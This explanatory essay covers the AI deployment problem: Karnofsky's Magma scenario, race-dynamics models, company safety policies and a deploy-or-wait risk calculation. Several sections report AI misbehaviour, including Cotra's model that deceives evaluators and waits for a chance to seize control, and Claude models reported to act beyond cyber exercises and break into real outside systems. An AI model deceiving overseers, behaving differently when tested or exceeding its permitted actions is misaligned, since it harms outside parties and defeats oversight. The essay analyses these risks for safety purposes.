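# The deployment problem for a cautious leading AI developer

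## What the deployment problem is

The deployment problem is the question of what an AI developer should do with a very powerful system when the developer has good but incomplete reasons to trust it and other developers are not far behind. Suppose a company's newest model can do most of the work of a research laboratory and has passed every safety test the company's staff could think of. Rivals need perhaps eight months to build something as capable, and the closest of them tests less and thinks the danger is exaggerated. If the company deploys the model and the tests missed something, the result could be an irreversible catastrophe. If it withholds the model, the closest rival releases a less thoroughly tested equivalent once it catches up.

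The company faces both action risk, the chance that its own system causes a catastrophe, and inaction risk, the chance that somebody else's system causes one while the company holds back. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the company uses the time to reduce these risks, because eight idle months would just let a less careful company take the lead.

Transformative AI is AI that can do most of the work of advancing science and technology, and so can change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The definition focuses on research because research compounds. A developer can run many copies of such a system and have some of them work on its successor. A system is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Misuse is a separate danger, in which a system does what a malicious person asks. A roughly aligned system, like the model in the example, behaves as intended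 as far as good testing shows, without proof that it always will. A developer's lead is the time a rival would need to build a system as capable as the developer's current one. Theft can end a lead overnight, because anyone who copies a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) more or less has the system.

### Why good test results do not settle the matter

Carmakers can make cars safe by testing them. They crash prototypes, which predicts fairly well what will happen on the road, and when the tests mislead, the result is usually a handful of accidents and a recall. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022) that this method could fail for advanced AI, and gave four reasons.

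Training a model against bad behaviour may teach it to conceal that behaviour. Suppose a developer catches its model faking results, changes the training, and afterwards catches less faking. The model may have become more honest, better at faking, or better at judging when someone will check, and the developer's count of incidents would fall in all three cases. Karnofsky called this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who hid his doping while winning the Tour de France seven times. His King Lear problem is that a system's good conduct while people can still switch it off is weak evidence of how it will behave once they cannot, just as the affection Lear's daughters showed while he was deciding their inheritance was weak evidence of how they would treat him afterwards. A developer cannot cleanly test this, because a faithful test would mean giving up control.

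The other two reasons concern the systems available for study. Researchers in 2022 had only weak models, which mostly could not carry out the sustained deception that worried Karnofsky, so they were like doctors who can experiment only on mice. And every method that worked on earlier systems might fail on ones far beyond human ability, a difficulty Karnofsky compared to preparing for first contact with extraterrestrials.

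*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), by Ajeya Cotra, describes how the concealment could arise. Cotra imagined a company that trains a model by rewarding whatever human evaluators approve of. Evaluators make mistakes, so a misleading answer sometimes earns more than an honest one. A model that understands its own training well enough can find those cases. It then earns the most reward by always looking safe and deceiving evaluators where they won't notice. Such a model passes every safety test, as an aligned model would. If the company catches it trying to seize control and penalises it, the model will probably learn to wait for a better opportunity.

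Cotra concluded that a takeover by AI was more likely than not, but only under three assumptions: that companies race ahead without pausing, that this way of training keeps working at much larger scale, and that companies take only basic precautions against a takeover. Cotra assumed the racing and the basic precautions as a starting point for discussion, not as forecasts. The argument is best read as showing that behavioural tests cannot rule out a deceptive model. It does not measure how often training produces one, and it does not exclude other kinds of evidence. Karnofsky thought that reading a model's internal workings might expose deception, since disguising those seems harder than faking good behaviour.

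By 2026 researchers had examples of AI misbehaviour to study. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations. Newer models did better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the training had improved or the newer models had recognised that they were in a test. The two expert teams could not settle this question, which is a real example of the Lance Armstrong problem.

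A real environment can also be mistaken for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. The models broke into real outside systems. So a developer cannot assume that its tests are isolated from the real world, or that a model will act differently when its actions have real effects.

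### The minefield

Karnofsky described the deployment problem in two 2022 essays, the shorter of which compared it to a race through a minefield. Each runner hopes to be ahead, but anyone who moves too quickly may set off a mine, and a single mine could endanger them all. This shared danger distinguishes the problem from ordinary commercial competition, where a reckless company mostly ruins itself.

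Karnofsky divided AI developers, whether companies or government projects, into cautious and incautious. A cautious developer takes the risk of misaligned AI seriously enough to give up speed or profit to reduce it. The aim is for cautious actors to have enough combined power at any given time to contain the incautious ones, either by preventing the release of a misaligned system or by preventing a released system from causing a catastrophe. No single cautious company has to win outright, but the cautious actors must stay strong as a group. Karnofsky therefore rejected simple abstention, because if everyone who worries about misaligned AI stops building it, the most powerful systems will probably belong to people who do not worry about it.

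The two-way division is crude, and Karnofsky left open who would decide which actors count as cautious enough. Leaders of a company can easily persuade themselves that their own systems are the safe ones. Markets do not separate cautious actors from incautious ones either. A company can often make a product sellable by training out the misbehaviour its staff can see, which may take much less work, and different work, than ruling out a hidden danger. A developer's safety tax is the extra time, money or capability it gives up for safety. Karnofsky thought the situation would remain nerve-wracking even at a tax of about 10 per cent more effort, because so many actors might decline to make that effort.

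Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview from July 2025, he described his job as advising the company on how to prepare for risks from advanced AI. His wife co-founded Anthropic and is its president, which gives him a large financial stake; he had disclosed her position in 2022. In the interview he denied that AI companies are caught in a race they would all like to leave. He said that too many of them do not believe in the risks and would be delighted at their better odds if Anthropic slowed down. This conclusion suits his employer, and outsiders can hardly check it because it concerns what other people privately want. Karnofsky admitted that he would have "egg on my face" if it proved wrong.

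### Magma, its monitor and the three phases

In the longer essay, Karnofsky used a method he called nearcasting. He assumed that transformative AI arrives in a world otherwise much like today's, and asked what the main parties should then do. His leading company is Magma, the imaginary developer from Cotra's argument, which has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within a year. Magma also has six months to two years to take extra safety measures before there is much chance that anyone else deploys a comparable system.

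That margin differs slightly from a lead in capability. Karnofsky allowed that Magma might have it because of better funding, talent or algorithms, but also because its closest competitors are about as careful and would also delay. Magma keeps improving its systems, and if it stays ahead, the contest can last much longer than two years.

The scenario also includes IAIA, an imaginary International AI Agency named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. It tracks projects that could produce transformative AI and works to censure or shut down dangerous ones. It could be anything from a private non-profit to a treaty-backed body. Karnofsky mostly pictured its power as informal, because it employs the best people and governments follow its recommendations by default. He also assumed that Magma and IAIA mean well and trust each other, which he conceded was optimistic.

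The scenario has three phases. In phase 1, nobody has a system that is both transformative and reliably aligned, though Magma may already have a powerful system that it considers too dangerous to use. Magma concentrates on alignment. It also protects its weights from theft and its networks from its own untrusted models, seeks deals with other developers, and produces evidence about the danger for everyone to use. IAIA monitors AI projects and presses the careless ones to behave more like Magma.

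Phase 2 begins when Magma has a powerful system it can rely on. The main danger now comes from other developers. Magma uses the system to find and patch security holes, improve alignment methods that it can share, and help IAIA detect dangerous projects. Magma also keeps building more capable systems, because containment depends on the safe systems remaining stronger in total than the unsafe ones.

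Karnofsky listed several ways phase 2 could go wrong. Alignment methods that worked on one generation of systems may fail on the next. Incautious developers may put in more resources and pull ahead. The offence–defence balance, meaning how much effort defenders need to counter a given effort by attackers, may also favour attackers so heavily that a few dangerous systems do catastrophic damage even when most systems are safe. For such cases he considered drastic action by governments, up to military threats.

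In phase 3, misaligned AI is no longer a serious threat anywhere. People can still misuse AI systems that obey them, and Karnofsky expected some individuals and governments to try to seize power with such systems.

He describes a developer making catastrophe unlikely for particular systems in particular uses, then facing the problem again with stronger ones, so he avoids saying that phase 2 starts when somebody "solves" alignment. The company with an eight-month lead has a model that seems roughly aligned. The company may already be in phase 2, or it may be in phase 1 with a model that has learned to pass tests. It would see much the same results either way, which matters because the two phases call for opposite treatment of the model.

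Karnofsky named six kinds of action open to cautious actors:

- Alignment: technical work to make misaligned systems less likely.
- Threat assessment: measuring how dangerous AI systems are, and demonstrating the danger to others.
- Avoiding races: deals between developers, from shared safety work up to mergers, that let each of them slow down.
- Selective information sharing: spreading safety methods widely while keeping weights and other dangerous knowledge from incautious actors.
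- Global monitoring: state-led efforts to find dangerous projects anywhere in the world and stop them.
- Defensive deployment: putting a trusted system to work on reducing the harm that other, less safe systems could do.

Only defensive deployment strictly requires a powerful system that its developer can trust. Work on the other five can start before such a system exists, though Karnofsky expected trusted AI to help with all of them.

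### How the assumptions compare with December 2026

Karnofsky did not expect events to follow his scenario closely. He suspected that real developers would face many smaller decisions. They might decide twenty times a year, for example, whether to release a system slightly more capable and dangerous than those already in use. The situation of developers in 2026 is much closer to this than to a single sudden jump in AI capability in an otherwise ordinary world.

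AI already speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's rate of improvement on well-defined tasks had about doubled, and tentatively credited AI assistance with some 80 per cent of the current speed-up. The estimate of a doubling is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Doubling the pace on tasks with clear answers is also still short of AI that does most scientific work. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and Magma's belief that transformative AI is close is more plausible than it was in 2022.

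A comfortable margin like Magma's is harder to find in practice, because several companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have models of similar strength. Anthropic's safety policy reflects the resulting dilemma. Karnofsky led the development of the version released in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), the company's main justification for that version is that if Anthropic slowed down to put safeguards in place and others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The company also found that its earlier policy gave it a reason not to declare that it had reached a high capability threshold, because reaching one would have triggered very costly measures or even a pause.

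Nothing like IAIA exists. Outside reviewers examine the leading companies, but largely on the companies' terms. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about research speed. Anthropic also held a veto over a METR review of its case on misalignment, but did not use it.

That case appears in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which gives a practical example of a claim of rough alignment. The company argues that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned in all its behaviour without its developers knowing. It bases this on experience with earlier models, an examination of its training processes and direct testing, though it acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The company also argues that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", but concedes that capabilities might change suddenly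 with scale. To the extent that the risk is low because models have limited abilities, the argument becomes less reassuring with each stronger model. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they worked only from the company's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight.

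Other developers share Anthropic's difficulty. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, states that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended. The researchers have tracked the properties that let an overseer catch a misbehaving model, and report that many are weakening, some faster than they expected.

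## Whether a cautious developer can stay in front

Karnofsky assumed that his hypothetical company had at least six months before anyone else was likely to deploy a comparable system. A real company has to build that lead over its rivals, and each month it spends on safety uses some of it up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this problem. Economists have since changed the model's assumptions and reached some different conclusions.

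### A race in which safety costs speed

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety precautions, s, between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The outcome then depends only on the winner's precautions. Its system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

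A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by an amount Δ. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. The rival can let the leader win, which is worth s(1 − e) to it: the chance that the leader's system works, times the value of that success to the rival. Or it can cut its own safety to just under s − Δ and win, which is worth about s − Δ. Overtaking pays if

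s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to Δ/e without losing the race to its rival, or complete safety if its lead is at least e.

Suppose the leader's capability is 0.8, the rival's is 0.6, and enmity is at its maximum of 1. The leader begins with complete safety and scores 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. The rival chooses a safety of 0.79, scores 0.6 − 0.79 = −0.19 and wins. The leader then cuts its safety to 0.98, the rival cuts its own to 0.77, and they continue in this way. The rival gives up only when it would have to drop all precautions to win, which would make a disaster certain. By then the leader's safety is down to 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. Halving the enmity would raise the leader's safety to 0.4. Doubling the lead as well would raise it to 0.8, leaving a 20 per cent chance of disaster.

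The enmity in this calculation is the rival's toward the leader. Even if the leader would be happy to see the rival succeed, that goodwill doesn't help the leader, because the rival is still just as tempted to overtake it.

The value of a lead depends on its size relative to the safety tax. If complete precautions would delay the leader by twelve months and its lead is three months, then at maximum enmity it can take a quarter of those precautions without losing the lead. Halving the tax would help as much as doubling the lead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which reuses the model to study a promise by AI firms to share extreme profits, similarly notes that when capability varies widely between firms, each firm needs to give up only a small part of its score to reach a given level of safety.

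The full model assigns each team a random capability between 0 and μ, so the size of the lead is also random. When μ is large, capability matters more than risk-taking. The chances of disaster below come from the paper's formulas with μ set to 1.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
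| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both increase the danger here, with one exception. If skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team taking risks. Surprisingly, the danger is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it, and a leader that sees a rival close behind does the same. A team without this information has less reason to think that cutting a particular corner will decide the race.

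The model leaves out disagreement about the danger. In it, every team knows exactly how much risk each cut to precautions adds, but the company with the eight-month lead could not tell from its tests how far to trust its own AI. A rival that thinks precautions achieve little will drop them without believing it is taking a risk.

### Firms that can respond to each other

In Armstrong's model, teams choose once, but real companies watch one another and can change speed at any time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that continually choose how fast to advance, from a full stop to full speed. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed rate slower than the firms' full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that permanently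 ends their profits. This risk continues during a pause because the dangerous system still exists.

Consider two firms that are level with each other and with the threshold. If they race, their profits grow faster, but they live with the risk. If they keep exactly to the threshold, they grow more slowly and run no risk. In the simplest case, where the risk does not depend on how far above the threshold they are, restraint is better for both of them when

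yearly risk of disaster > (1 − g) × yearly profit growth from racing,

where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed. If racing would add about 20 per cent a year to both firms' profits and safety progresses at half speed, restraint is worthwhile only when racing carries more than a 10 per cent yearly risk of disaster. That is an alarming amount of risk for a firm to accept. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if they also counted the harm to society.

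In the model, racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, and "pacing" is the only one when it is high. In between, both are possible, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Faster safety progress and more patient firms favour pacing. When both firms pace, the leader advances to a chosen distance above the threshold and stops until either safety research or its rival catches up. The rival races the whole way. The leader can stop because the rival, once level, has its own reason to stop. So caution does not always require staying in front. But if two level firms are already too far above the threshold, they race, so it can become too late for restraint.

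In the newer model, unlike Armstrong's, information about a rival's progress reduces the danger. If firms can conceal their progress until they deploy it, pacing becomes harder to sustain, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The results differ because a team in Armstrong's model can use what it learns only to decide how far to cut its precautions, while a firm in the newer model can also use it to check that stopping is safe. Since companies do respond to each other, the newer result seems the better guide to whether they should disclose what they have built.

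Both firms in this model face the same risk and know what it is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which also models two players, makes a similar assumption, that both sides learn about safety at the same rate, and lists it among its limitations. A careless rival that believes the risk is low will behave like a firm in the low-risk case, however high the risk is. A demonstration of the risk that changes the rival's mind could help a cautious leader more than a few extra months of lead.

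*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that when an industry splits into more firms, more of a fixed pool of resources goes into speed.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds a little evidence on how people behave. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Participants who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often, and those who were ahead chose it less often. Participants also tended to copy an opponent's unsafe choice. These findings come from exploratory analyses of a game, and a volunteer playing it has far less to lose than a chief executive. But the findings fit Karnofsky's hope that a careful leader with a comfortable margin will stay careful, and they suggest that overtaking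 a careless company could make it more careless.

### How large the lead is in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into an Intelligence Index. When it introduced a new version of the index on 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first with 58 points, one ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and eight ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A day later, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Google first, with 59 points for Argon's successor. By 17 November, Anthropic had regained first place with Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists it at 65, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra second, about three points behind.

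Google's return shows how quickly a follower can catch up. It had gone more than seven months without a new proprietary model above its smaller Flash class. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon then scored 23 points higher than Google's previous model of that size on the older version of the index. That is roughly three points a month, and at that rate Anthropic's November lead over OpenAI would equal about a month of progress. The conversion is crude because the tests have changed and a one-point gain does not always represent the same improvement. But it is reasonably consistent with the view of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Constantin's *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) quotes him as writing that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

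Even the ranking of the leaders depends on the test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of commercially valuable work such as chip design and biology, but they thought it was bad at software engineering.

The gap to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is larger. Most of the best ones are Chinese. In Artificial Analysis' October ranking the strongest, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46, 12 points behind the leader, and its developer had not yet released the weights. The best models with released weights scored 32, less than Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5. At three points a month, these gaps would be about four and nine months. On the previous version of the index, however, the open-weight gap was only three points. The new version relies much more on private test questions, so a good part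 of the gap depends on what the index measures. Kimi K3.1 Pro came first in one of the nine tests, which measures work in a computer terminal. A lead over Chinese developers also does little for a cautious American company whose closest rivals are American.

All these rankings cover models that outsiders can test. A company's real lead depends on its best internal system, which can already be helping to build the next one, so its ranking can overstate or understate that lead. Google let only selected users try Carbon when it took first place. Anthropic, as Constantin reports, has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the filters that catch misuse. Such a pause reduces revenue and public standing, but the company can keep using its best model for research. Anthropic has also begun a trial in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier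 before using it for research on future models. This wait slightly reduces its research lead.

### What companies did when caution was costly

Developers have made their safety policies depend partly on what their rivals do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), its policy on severe risks, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

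The last of these conditions offers less protection than it seems to. In the two-team example, the leader takes more precautions than its rival at every step but still ends up with a safety level of 0.2. The check on overall risk could stop this decline, but OpenAI would carry it out itself, under pressure to release.

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy tied increasingly strict safeguards to increasingly capable models. The original policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Anthropic removed this general commitment in February 2026.

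Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite besides the danger of falling behind less careful developers. Tests often could not establish whether a model had passed a threshold, so the company had only a weak case for asking others to act. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still commits the company to delay in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those able to replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all relevant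 competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

These promises do not cover the situation that defines the deployment problem, in which a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but does not commit to doing so. The promise for a clear leader also requires evidence about competitors' unreleased models, which a company will seldom have. With several American companies a month or a few months apart, it is hard to see how either promise could apply today.

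Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read AI commentator, reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded such promises by AI companies are worthless. Anthropic can reply that it changed the policy openly and before the most demanding requirements applied. But a promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew this one because it expected pausing to hurt it.

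Nine months later Anthropic slowed down anyway. On 30 November Amodei announced that it would delay pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, for its next generation from November to January. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was also moving more than 100 employees to alignment, security and related work, after moving dozens in earlier months. According to Amodei, no incident forced the decision, and the delay will be extended if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January.

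Fudenberg and Koh note that soon after Amodei called in September for slower development, his rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk voiced support for the general idea. Voicing support does not by itself require a company to give anything up.

Anthropic's delay shows that a company at the frontier will sometimes give up time for safety. This would surprise anyone who applied Armstrong's model mechanically. But six weeks is a short delay. Anthropic had the top model on the Artificial Analysis index in mid-November, and it may lose first place because of the delay, but it will probably remain among the leaders. No company has yet faced a year-long delay in which it expected careless rivals to pass it permanently.

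### Whether being at the front brings influence

Anthropic's founders had to explain why people worried about AI should build it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) answers with a strategy he calls the "Race to the Top". In this strategy, a careful company publishes safety methods that others can adopt and shows that responsible practices are compatible with commercial success. It also attracts good staff, which puts pressure on competitors. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

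Some public evidence supports the argument. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies broadly similar to its first scaling policy within months. Laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice now require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Other companies also introduced filters to block help with biological weapons. Still, Anthropic is judging its own influence, and nobody knows how many of these steps its competitors and governments would have taken without it. The company also admits that its thresholds did not create the agreement about risks it had hoped for.

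The main criticism of the strategy is that Anthropic speeds up the race. Amodei concedes part of this, saying that the leading company has more influence, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". The criticism carries more weight now than when Anthropic trailed OpenAI, because METR estimates that Anthropic's rate of improvement on well-defined tasks has about doubled. Nolan reports that on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to call for a ban on using AI to build more capable AI. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in the preceding months.

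Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that Anthropic's example encourages others to improve their safety practices. He objects that it also encourages them to race to superintelligence, and that even the best current practices are badly inadequate. He also points to Amodei's concession that a company can exert some of this influence without being first. If second place is enough, the extra influence from leading has to justify all the extra acceleration.

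This last point seems right, and it weakens the case for leading more than the case for taking part. To influence others through hiring pressure and published methods, a company needs to attract talented people and build models that resemble everyone else's, but it hardly needs to be three points ahead on an index. A lead does give a company time to work on safety, as in Armstrong's model, but that is a reason to use up the lead, and the company loses the benefit if it keeps racing to preserve it. Anthropic's delay is some evidence that it accepts this. Its revised policy suggests otherwise, because fear of losing its place at the frontier was a main reason it dropped its general promise to pause.

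### Whether safety sells

Caution would be less of a disadvantage if customers, investors and employees rewarded it. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after the delay was announced. Less than two weeks earlier, the company had completed the largest initial public offering on record, which raised $81 billion according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). A reputation for caution has not prevented Anthropic from raising money, which buys the computing power that keeps a company near the front.

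The share price is weak evidence for anything more. It was one morning's movement, and the same announcement also called for federal regulation. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established AI firms, so investors may have welcomed the proposed rules more than the delay. Unconfirmed rumours that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption may also have affected the price. Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead, which suggests that safety does not always pay for itself.

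Customers are also likely to reward only the kinds of safety they can see. A business will pay for an agent that does not delete its files or leak its data, but it cannot tell whether a model is concealing its aims.

The burden of safety measures may also grow as models improve. Anthropic says it introduced its present safeguards against chemical and biological weapons on its own and at reasonable cost. But it cites a report by the research organisation RAND which judged that protecting model weights from the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. A company with a longer lead would have more time to work on the problem, but would probably still need that help.

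## Deciding whether to deploy or wait

A cautious developer deciding whether to deploy its system or wait should compare its action risk with its inaction risk. A short calculation shows which inputs determine which risk is greater, and why even an honest developer can get the comparison wrong.

### The break-even risk

Let a be the action risk, the chance that the developer's system causes a catastrophe if deployed. Let b be the inaction risk, the chance that other developers' systems cause one if the developer waits. The deployed system may reduce the danger from others, for example by finding security holes before a hostile system can use them. Let r be the share of b that deployment removes, so the danger from others falls to b(1 − r).

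If the developer never deploys, the world avoids a catastrophe with probability 1 − b. If it deploys, the world has to survive both dangers. When these are independent, the probability of that is (1 − a)(1 − b(1 − r)). Deploying is therefore better than never deploying when

a < br / (1 − b(1 − r)).

Suppose the danger from others (b) is 20 per cent and deployment reduces it by 30 per cent (r). The danger from others falls to 14 per cent, and the break-even value of the new system's own risk (a) is 0.06/0.86, or about 7 per cent. If r is only 5 per cent, the break-even value is about 1.2 per cent. A system with a 2 per cent risk would then make the world more dangerous, even though the danger from rivals is ten times as great. Deploying a safer system adds a source of danger while the rivals' systems remain, so it is worthwhile only if the new system prevents more harm than it risks.

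The share r can be negative. A deployment that shows rivals what is possible, or frightens them into testing less, increases the danger from others, and then no value of a is low enough to justify deploying. Small risks also add up. Twenty deployments, each with an independent 1 per cent risk, carry a combined risk of about 18 per cent.

The assumption of independence is doubtful. If alignment is very difficult, the developer's system and its rivals' may well fail for the same reason, since they are trained in similar ways. Deployment then adds less danger, because a catastrophe would often have happened anyway. In the extreme case, where the smaller danger occurs only when the larger one does, deploying is better whenever a is below b itself, here 20 per cent. Developers should be wary of this argument, because it could be used to justify deploying almost any system slightly safer than the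 competition. It also ignores the extra time people would have to find a solution if the developer did not cause the catastrophe first.

### What waiting changes

While the developer waits, it can test and repair its system, so a falls. But its rivals catch up, and a system protects the world best while it is stronger than the systems it defends against, so r falls too. The table shows the total risk of catastrophe for four choices and three values of b. The inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

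| Choice | b = 10% | b = 20% | b = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now (a = 6%, r = 30%) | 12.6% | 19.2% | 32.3% |
| Deploy in three months (a = 3%, r = 20%) | 10.8% | 18.5% | 34.0% |
| Deploy in six months (a = 2%, r = 5%) | 11.3% | 20.6% | 39.2% |
| Never deploy | 10.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |

When b is 20 per cent, a three-month wait is best. For small probabilities, the total risk is roughly a + b − br, so waiting reduces the risk as long as a falls by more than br does. In the first three months, a falls by three percentage points and br by two. In the next three, a falls by one point and br by three. A developer that has already waited six months would do better to leave the system unused.

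The best choice depends on b. If b is 10 per cent, the developer should never deploy, and if it is 40 per cent, the developer should deploy at once. Two developers with the same system and test results could reach opposite decisions because one thinks worse of its rivals.

Doubling b or r has much the same effect as halving a, so the most important input is the one with the largest relative uncertainty, which is probably r. A developer can test its own system and study its rivals' released models, but it cannot determine by experiment how much of a future catastrophe its defences would prevent. The length of the lead also affects the calculation mainly through r. If rivals were so far behind that r stayed at 30 per cent, waiting six months would reduce the total risk to 15.7 per cent when b is 20 per cent, and would be the best choice.

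### Why developers may get the numbers wrong

The company that estimates these inputs also gains money and influence from deploying, so it has an incentive to underestimate a and overestimate b and r. Modest errors in all three can reverse the answer. Suppose the true values of a, b and r are 8, 15 and 20 per cent, but the company estimates 6, 20 and 30 per cent. It would believe that deploying now reduces the total risk from 20 to 19.2 per cent, when deploying would actually raise it from 15 to 19 per cent.

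For example, Anthropic at first interpreted its models' break-ins during cybersecurity tests favourably. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company wrote to Congress blaming the configuration error and denying that the break-ins pointed to misaligned aims in its models. It later walked the letter back. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better, but defended its overall record by pointing to safety measures that had cost it money.

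Even the most careful developer should sometimes conclude that a rival has the safer system, because alignment also depends on luck. In 2022 the forecaster Eli Lifland and a co-author illustrated this with two imaginary companies, one of which puts three-quarters as much effort into alignment as the other. Each system's alignment varies randomly around its developer's effort. When the more careful company tests its own system, it finds about 30 per cent of the time that the world would be better off relying on its rival's. A real company that never reaches this conclusion is probably not judging impartially.

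Honest errors cause a further problem when several developers can each deploy without the others' agreement. Suppose deployment would add one percentage point to the total risk, and five developers with comparable systems each estimate this effect independently, with a typical error (standard deviation) of three points. Each developer has a 37 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that deployment would reduce the risk, and the chance that at least one of the five does so is about 90 per cent. The most optimistic developer therefore determines whether a system is deployed, and its estimate is usually too optimistic. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this effect the unilateralist's curse.

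The unilateralist's curse may still affect a developer with a long lead. Nobody else can deploy a comparable system yet, but the developer may have got ahead because it worried less than the others and moved faster. The curse applies almost directly when several companies are a few months apart, as in late 2026.

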